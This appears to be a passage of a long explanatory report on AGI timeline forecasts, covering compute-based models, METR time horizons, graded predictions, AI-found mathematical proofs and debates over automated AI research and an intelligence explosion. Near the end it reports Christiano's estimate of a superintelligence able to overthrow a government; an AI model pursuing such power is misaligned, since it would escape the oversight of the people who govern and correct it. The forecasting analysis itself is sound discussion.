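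Before anyone had measured time horizons, the best-known attempt to calculate a date started from the human brain. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does roughly 10²⁴ in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), by which time a person is an adult. Cotra thought a machine would probably need far more, because neural networks learn less efficiently than children, and she gave several estimates based on different comparisons with biology. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger.

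The result was a 50% date of around 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to around 2040, partly because AI was improving faster than she had expected. The method's weakness was that nobody could check its central number, the amount of computing power required, until somebody built the machine. By 2026 she was writing mostly about the observable abilities of AI systems.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project combine the two approaches. Their model projects the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The model also estimates how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It includes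 AI's contributions to research along the way, which can speed up progress. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

At first, they used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They had to decide which horizon such a coder would have, and they weren't sure any finite number was right. In August 2026 they added two other methods. One is based on AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite of the three, is based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

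An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple version of the uplift method puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

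In November, the group concluded that its model's forecast had been too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on the doubled pace of progress reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

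They then tried several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

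When they also required the model's runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model produced a later date than February. Overall, they estimate a 35% to 65% chance of AGI, by their top-expert definition, before 2028.

These methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent. Most rely on recent figures from Anthropic, and two extend trends in how much help or automation the company has reported. The filtered model also deserves less confidence than its precise date suggests. Its authors kept only runs from a part of the distribution they had considered very unlikely three months earlier, and they haven't settled why the original model was wrong.

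Outsiders can't fully check the evidence that prompted the change either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The November forecast is a serious warning from people who follow the subject closely, but it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

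### Work that a computer can't mark

METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work. An employee deals with colleagues, vague instructions and clients who change their minds, and often nobody can say for months whether the work was good. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed widely between fields. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

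If AI improves at the same pace in every type of work, then work in which its horizon is a thousand times shorter is only about ten doublings behind. That is three years at the current pace and just under six at the older one. The lag could be much longer if AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check, and evaluators have begun to test whether it does.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But models are getting better at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier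 were "clearly below" it. These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the study, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, evaluators gave agents the main research questions from two AI papers that hadn't yet come out, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing credits, and asked them to do the research. The agents fell short. Using unpublished papers ensured that the agents couldn't have read the answers, though two papers are a very small sample.

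Even in programming, passing an automatic check is easier than producing work that somebody can use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked but wasn't ready to use because it had too few tests, bad formatting or other quality problems. Those agents date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's.

Newer evidence comes from the AI companies' own employees. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its agents perform on real research work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

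A 46% success rate on tasks of that length suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. At the current pace, closing that gap would take a little less than a year.

The gap looks much larger at a higher success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with horizons projected from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's results implied and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

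That projection is probably too high. It gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50%. Some tasks that employees give to agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at almost nine tenths of the others to reach 80%.

Even so, the low figure points to a real difference between the two kinds of work. Agents fail at a fifth of 12-minute tasks but complete nearly half of those lasting several hours, so length is not their main limit. Much of the difficulty must come from something else, such as missing background or unclear instructions, which a longer time horizon won't necessarily fix.

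Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. This is the most important objection to extending METR's line, since a constant gap would only delay the dates, while a growing one could delay them indefinitely. But four months is a short period, and employees may hand over increasingly awkward tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would make the measured horizon rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

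None of these tests shows whether an AI system can get better at a job over months, as an employee does. Each of METR's tasks starts with someone new to the work and ends within days, so a system with no lasting memory can do very well on them. Hendrycks and colleagues' test also measures long-term memory storage, which a time horizon could miss entirely, and GPT-5 scored zero on that part.

### More code, fewer releases, and a robot

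A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined whether AI's programming ability has led to more software. It found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Both figures could be true. Suppose writing code takes 36 of every 100 hours that go into a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the other 64. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the total to about 77. The team can then produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64 hours would remain.

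The 36 hours are invented to fit the result, which may have other explanations. Some of the extra code may be of little value, or firms may not yet have reorganised their work around AI. The study does show that a large gain on one part of a job can produce a much smaller gain in finished work while people do the rest. It doesn't rule out AI learning to do the rest. If AI learns to do it, releases could rise suddenly, and a forecast that extended the 30% trend would be too low.

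METR's scale includes almost no physical work. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

That is impressive for a general-purpose model, and it weakens the idea that AI will need a separate breakthrough to control a body. But a factory or a hospital couldn't use a robot that fails two times in five, and a simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and people who get in the way. A single test also can't show a trend. If AGI has to do every job, including a surgeon's or a plumber's, the time horizon doesn't measure a large part of what AGI requires.

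## How earlier forecasts turned out

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Only 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities, and they reduced each of these to a single year. The most common dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, consistent with the sceptics' joke that AGI has been twenty years away for seventy years. They found no support for a related joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

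Many forecasts differed from the most common one. Armstrong later calculated how far ahead different groups' predictions fell, and Grace (2016) published the figures in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Of all the predictions, 36% fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% more than 75 years ahead. The 10-to-25-year share was 54% for people working on AGI but 27% for other AI researchers.

Grace also corrected the paper's other well-known result, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used instead a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts.

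The collection is also skewed toward earlier dates, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to publish a date. It seems to count a 1970s survey of computer scientists as one prediction, although most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

Recent surveys fit the pattern badly:

| Forecast made | Group | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
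| 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | 2050, if this century | 24 |

The rows use different definitions of AGI, but the three for AI researchers share one. If AGI always seemed equally distant, the researchers' date would have moved one year later every year. Instead, it stayed the same for six years and then moved earlier by thirteen years. Many of the people who follow AI most closely now give dates less than ten years away, which is sooner than the joke implies.

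Even if forecasters had always said AGI was twenty years away, that wouldn't show that it is far off. If AGI arrived in 2035, every such forecast made after 2015 would have been too late.

### A famous problem, 28 years early

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but forecasters have given dates for smaller milestones, and some of those have passed. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

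The 2023 version of the question required an AI, given a list of famous unsolved problems, to "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected this to take 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks in the survey.

Less than two years after the 2024 survey, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presented a proof that under the equations for fluid motion, a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the proof. A computer checked every step in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

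OpenAI's procedure closely matched the survey's wording. The company had an unreleased model attempt all six remaining Millennium problems, and the agents finished the Navier-Stokes problem after about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

People disagree about how independent the agents were. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had a breakthrough on August 15, and that OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of solved problems. OpenAI says that its agents did not see the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data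 from their use of its products helped improve its models. This affects who deserves credit but makes little difference to the forecast, which was wrong by 28 years.

On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Although this is the greater of the two results, it fits the survey's condition less well because a human mathematician contributed,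 so the Navier–Stokes proof is the better test of the researchers' forecast.

The survey also counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year, if it chose to. By that definition, AI may have reached the milestone some months before anyone announced a proof.

### What the expert panel expected

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, a looser question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Both 2026 proofs meet that description. A quarter of the experts had put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter had put it at 30% or less.

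Each of these answers gave the event some chance, so none is simply wrong. Scorers judge them by how much probability they gave to what happened. When an event occurs, one common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and 1. An 81% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04, a 60% forecast 0.16, and a 30% forecast 0.49, about twice the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. By this measure the median expert did fairly well on 2040. But the panel also put the chance by 2030 at only 20%, according to the news site Aigazine, for a penalty of 0.64.

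Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and went through his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
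| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by 2030.

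The panel made the same kind of mistake over a much shorter period in spring 2026. When the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that METR already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8.

Overall, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Something they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd counts himself among those who underestimated progress, though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous problem like these by December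 2027.

He blames two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to the older trend. He also misjudged what low scores mean. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months gains only two points in the first six months. Extending that gain in a straight line gives 10% after two years, while continued doubling gives 32%.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several of them concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, so his ranking of the groups applies mainly to those subjects. The ranking would be more convincing if it also covered a field where AI had disappointed people.

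### The people who got the scores right

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests in which forecasters' predictions of AI test scores were too low, and experts' predictions were even lower. Researchers in a survey also expected AI to need years to write a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months of the survey.

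One group did much better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the events of 2025 for a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
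| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. About two thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. A smaller crowd answering Metaculus's question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* came almost as close, estimating 42.4%.

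These forecasters were mostly young and worked in or around AI, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* draws what it calls the naive inference that, if they were right about the scores, the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030.

The survey gives good reason to distrust that inference. Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores very slightly better than those who expected it sooner. Some people with late dates do expect slow progress on tests, but others expect fast progress and think test scores are weak evidence about real work. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil as an example of the second view. Someone who holds it can predict every score correctly and still believe that AGI is decades away.

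### Promises that came too early

Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that marks famous predictions as hits or misses. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four were misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit was AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

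Todd's verdict that company leaders were only a little too optimistic differs from the website's success rate of one in five because the two measure different things. The website marks each prediction as pass or fail, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades. Todd looked at how late the predictions were. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

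The fourth and oldest miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country is still short of them, so his advice about training was bad regardless of how well AI reads scans. AI Forecast Ledger judges the prediction by headcount, although Hinton was mainly forecasting how well AI would read scans. Even if AI did that better than radiologists, they could still have plenty to do, because they also examine patients and advise other doctors.

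Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the whole economy have been right so far. Todd agrees that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared, as he had predicted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. The economic record fits their view, but it also fits the view that AI is about to change the economy and hasn't had time, since even the most aggressive forecasters did not expect mass unemployment by 2026.

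The same forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI. This suggests that AI has improved at more than passing tests, because companies wouldn't spend $100 billion a year on AI that could do nothing else. But $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, so revenue can exceed every forecast for some time before economists see an effect in GDP figures.

### "AI 2027" after eighteen months

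The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Todd, citing their own assessment, reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, and he considers it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored. It underestimated the leading AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026, putting it at $38 billion when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

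If progress continued at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario came out in April 2025, about 32 months before the end of 2027. Those 32 months would become about 36 at 90% of the pace and about 46 at 70%.

That calculation relies heavily on the part of the story that has already happened, which was easier to predict. The most dramatic events in *AI 2027* follow from AI taking over AI research and making progress much faster, and most of that lies ahead. If the acceleration is weaker than *AI 2027* predicts, the scenario could score badly for 2027 even after scoring well for 2025 and 2026. Authors who judge their own scenario may also be generous in counting vague passages as true.

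The same people scored well when outsiders graded their forecasts, though they tended slightly to overestimate progress. In AI Digest's survey, Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and his colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they expected.

### What makes a forecast gradable

Armstrong and Sotala wanted predictions to describe something people could observe. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 nearly meets that standard. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecast of an "Omega point" around 2040 doesn't meet it until somebody works out from his paper what would count as one.

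Forecasters who want to be held to account have to specify the event, the deadline and who will judge the outcome, and a number helps. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, predicted in 2025 that shopping by AI agents would take off, reaching either 5% of a large retailer's online sales or $5 billion in advertising. Agents did buy things, but neither figure was reached, so the report counted the prediction as a miss. Lee considers it the report's most useful prediction, because the miss showed that agent shopping existed but was still small. Overall, the report scored its own predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

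Its list for the following year ends with "AGI 2027". It doesn't define AGI, and the only reason it gives is that AI is improving so fast. Without a definition, one reader could truthfully say in a year's time that AGI had arrived and another that it was nowhere near. Lee concedes that a slogan for the report's tenth anniversary may not deserve such scrutiny, and that leaving AGI undefined might even be honest when nobody agrees on a definition. But the forecast can't turn out to be wrong, so it gives readers no information.

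AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores 18 hopes from a 2024 essay by Amodei, such as ending most disease. In November 2026 their average was 18 out of 100. That number isn't enough to judge his forecast. The website admits that the scores are its own judgement, and Amodei was describing what might happen in the five to ten years *after* powerful AI arrives, so a low score today doesn't mean he was wrong.

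Strict rules also have a drawback. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI operating independently will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The publication rule guards against false claims, but a proof that a computer checked in September 2026 won't count until a journal publishes it. The median is therefore too late if read as a forecast of AI's ability.

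### From test scores to whole jobs

The people who underestimated AI's scores often also forecast that AGI is decades away. Those forecasts may underestimate AI progress too.

There is a fair case for this. The mistakes were large, mostly in one direction and shared by researchers, superforecasters and the public. They also had a general cause, since anyone who expects a fast trend to fall back will make the same error about any ability that is improving quickly. And the mathematics result was no minor task. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem about three years *after* machines could outperform people at every task. (That isn't a contradiction, since human mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.)

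But AI reached that milestone without reaching others that researchers had expected to come first. In the same survey, they expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it solved a Millennium problem, yet in November 2026 the best language model still failed in 39 of 100 attempts to control a simulated robot. Researchers were wrong about the order of the milestones as well as the speed. An early success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about the remaining tasks than it would be if AI mastered tasks in order of difficulty.

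Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and few jobs offer such clear feedback. Progress has been very fast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024.

An invented example shows how far the evidence should move someone. Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities and thinks the Navier–Stokes proof had a 5% chance of coming this early if progress is slow, and a 50% chance otherwise:

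| Possibility | Probability before the proof | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is slow everywhere | 50% | 9% |
| Progress is fast only where a computer can check the answers | 30% | 55% |
| Progress is fast everywhere | 20% | 36% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of an early proof, then divided by the total of the three results. The forecaster should now consider fast progress everywhere much more likely, and an AGI date based on slow progress should move earlier. But fast progress only on checkable work is still one and a half times as likely as fast progress everywhere, as it was before the proof, and another hundred theorems wouldn't change that ratio.

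One of the State of AI Report's new predictions concerns work that is hard to check. The report predicts that within a year an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of real work, without anyone replacing the underlying model. New employees learn on the job in much the same way, but current AI systems are bad at it. Lee warns that the prediction will be hard to grade because every company measures failure differently.

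## Why informed people still disagree when the definition is fixed

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil to discuss whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, while Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20%. Patel writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on much more than he had expected, including that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

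This gap comes from a disagreement about how AI will improve from here. Both men follow the same measurements, and they answered the same question, so different definitions of AGI can't explain the gap.

Most disagreements among informed people who share a definition of AGI are about whether today's methods can produce it, whether AI will greatly speed up AI research, and whether a machine that can do the tasks in a job can do the job. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that claims about AI's future usually combine a direction with a speed. For example, AI may well take over more and more of AI research but take longer than a few years to do so.

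### Can today's methods get there?

People who doubt today's methods most often cite the survey by the scientific society AAAI (2025), in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

About two thirds of the 475 replies came from academics and about a fifth from students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% therefore probably describes fewer than 475 people, all of whom wanted to give an opinion about AGI.

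The question also covered every current approach, not just language models. The respondents' doubts were therefore broader than those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for him.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents wanted to add a large amount of symbolic AI, the older kind that follows explicit rules of logic, to current methods. In the society's figures, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as people. Those who thought so were only about a third of everyone who took the survey.

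AI has since proved some of the most famous open theorems in mathematics, which makes it much harder to argue that current methods can't reason. Supporters of symbolic AI can still claim some of the credit. Neural networks found the proofs, but Lean, which checked them, applies fixed rules of logic in the older symbolic tradition, so people who expected a mixture of the two kinds of AI were partly right.

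In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell says the field is missing many basic concepts and that language models may be a detour on the way to AGI. His coauthor Peter Norvig thinks researchers already have the basic template, as the Wright brothers did for the aeroplane. If Norvig is right, the rest is engineering, and forecasters can learn a lot from extending trends. But if the field still lacks basic concepts, those trends may level off at an unpredictable point, because nobody can schedule the discovery of a concept.

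Efficient learning is the best candidate for a missing concept. Language models train on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they don't get better at a particular job over months of doing it. Patel has argued for a year and a half that this makes them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. An editor improves by learning which cuts a particular client likes, and general skill is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

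The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI raises a related worry about data. It argues that text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and that an agent can get this knowledge only by acting in the world. Watching videos doesn't solve the problem, because a passive viewer never finds out what its own actions would do. Yet the chapter also argues that there is no intrinsic obstacle to building robots that perform as well as people.

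People who expect AGI soon have two main answers. The first is that inefficient learning matters less for a machine than for a person, because a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Training once works well for knowledge that every user needs, such as tax law, but badly for knowledge that exists in only one office, such as which supplier always delivers late.

Kokotajlo accepts that AI learns inefficiently but expects the weakness to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research needed to fix it. On his view, today's methods only have to be good enough for AI research, which is a much lower bar than AGI if he is right that AI will be able to do that research first.

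Patel suggests measuring general progress by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which is a fair test of learning. Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game shop. But an AI might need a thousand times as much practice as a teenager, so testers would also have to count the hours of play. Current models already do very well in the short, unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so the most informative games would be those that take people weeks to master.

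### Will AI speed up AI research?

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. As Smith (2026) summarizes it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself even smarter. Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over a version called the software-only singularity. In this version, the number of chips stays fixed and the amount of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI uses those chips and data more efficiently for research, which produces still better AI. The loop continues until the world gets something like ten years of progress in six months.

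Such a loop doesn't have to explode, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. In the invented example below, the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and every doubling makes research twice as fast. The outcome depends on how much more research the next doubling needs:

| Doubling | If each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | If each needs 2.5 times as much |
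|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7 months | 19 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 23 months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 29 months |
| **All five** | **about 3 years** | **about 8 years** |

AI helps just as much in both columns, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubted that the help would keep growing like this. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so even a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one cluster of chips have to queue for it. If the queue meant each doubling made research only a quarter faster, the doublings in the first column would take 12, 14, 17, 21 and 25 months. Testing ideas on small models takes less compute but may not help either, because many of the most important improvements seem to work only at large scale.

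He also thought people underrated how messy a researcher's job is, and he expected AI research to be about as hard to automate as other work done on a computer. But he called these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold for several months without much growth in computing power.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot afterwards. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, holds views much closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, unless companies slow down, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

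#### What the companies' figures show

AI already does a good deal of research inside the leading companies. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives figures for two of them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use coding agents most were using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

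The OpenAI figure measures spending on the agents, so it shows how much researchers use them, not how much they discover. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is better evidence because it concerns results. According to Patel, the estimate covers progress on well-scoped tasks.

Doubling the pace of progress is still far from an explosion. Patel expects automated research to fit into a single year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so he is forecasting roughly six times the recent average pace. Ten years of progress in six months would be twenty times the normal pace. The present figures are what one would expect in the early stages of either speed-up, but also if the speed-up stopped at two or three times the normal pace.

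Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to Anthropic's figures in September 2026 by listing things that people confuse. He argued that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process. Even an automated process needn't produce faster progress, he added, and faster progress needn't become explosive. In Anthropic's chart, the share of work at "Level 5", which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still zero.

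METR's estimate, published two months later, weakens one step in his argument, because more automation does seem to have brought faster progress at Anthropic. He could answer that progress on well-scoped tasks is the wrong thing to measure. He points out that individual scientists have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI might make this worse by giving everyone similar ideas. He thinks people can see real progress only in retrospect, so companies may optimise for something else in the meantime.

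#### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel thinks AI research is unusually easy to measure. Developers can test a language model on text it hasn't seen and calculate its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. An AI that does research can try thousands of changes and keep those that reduce the loss. An AI company will accept a training method that works even if nobody understands why, whereas mathematicians mostly want to understand something.

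He also thinks many discoveries in the field come from combining existing ideas, which AI is very good at. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The example is suggestive, but discoveries look easier in hindsight, and in 2015 nobody knew which of the many available ideas to combine.

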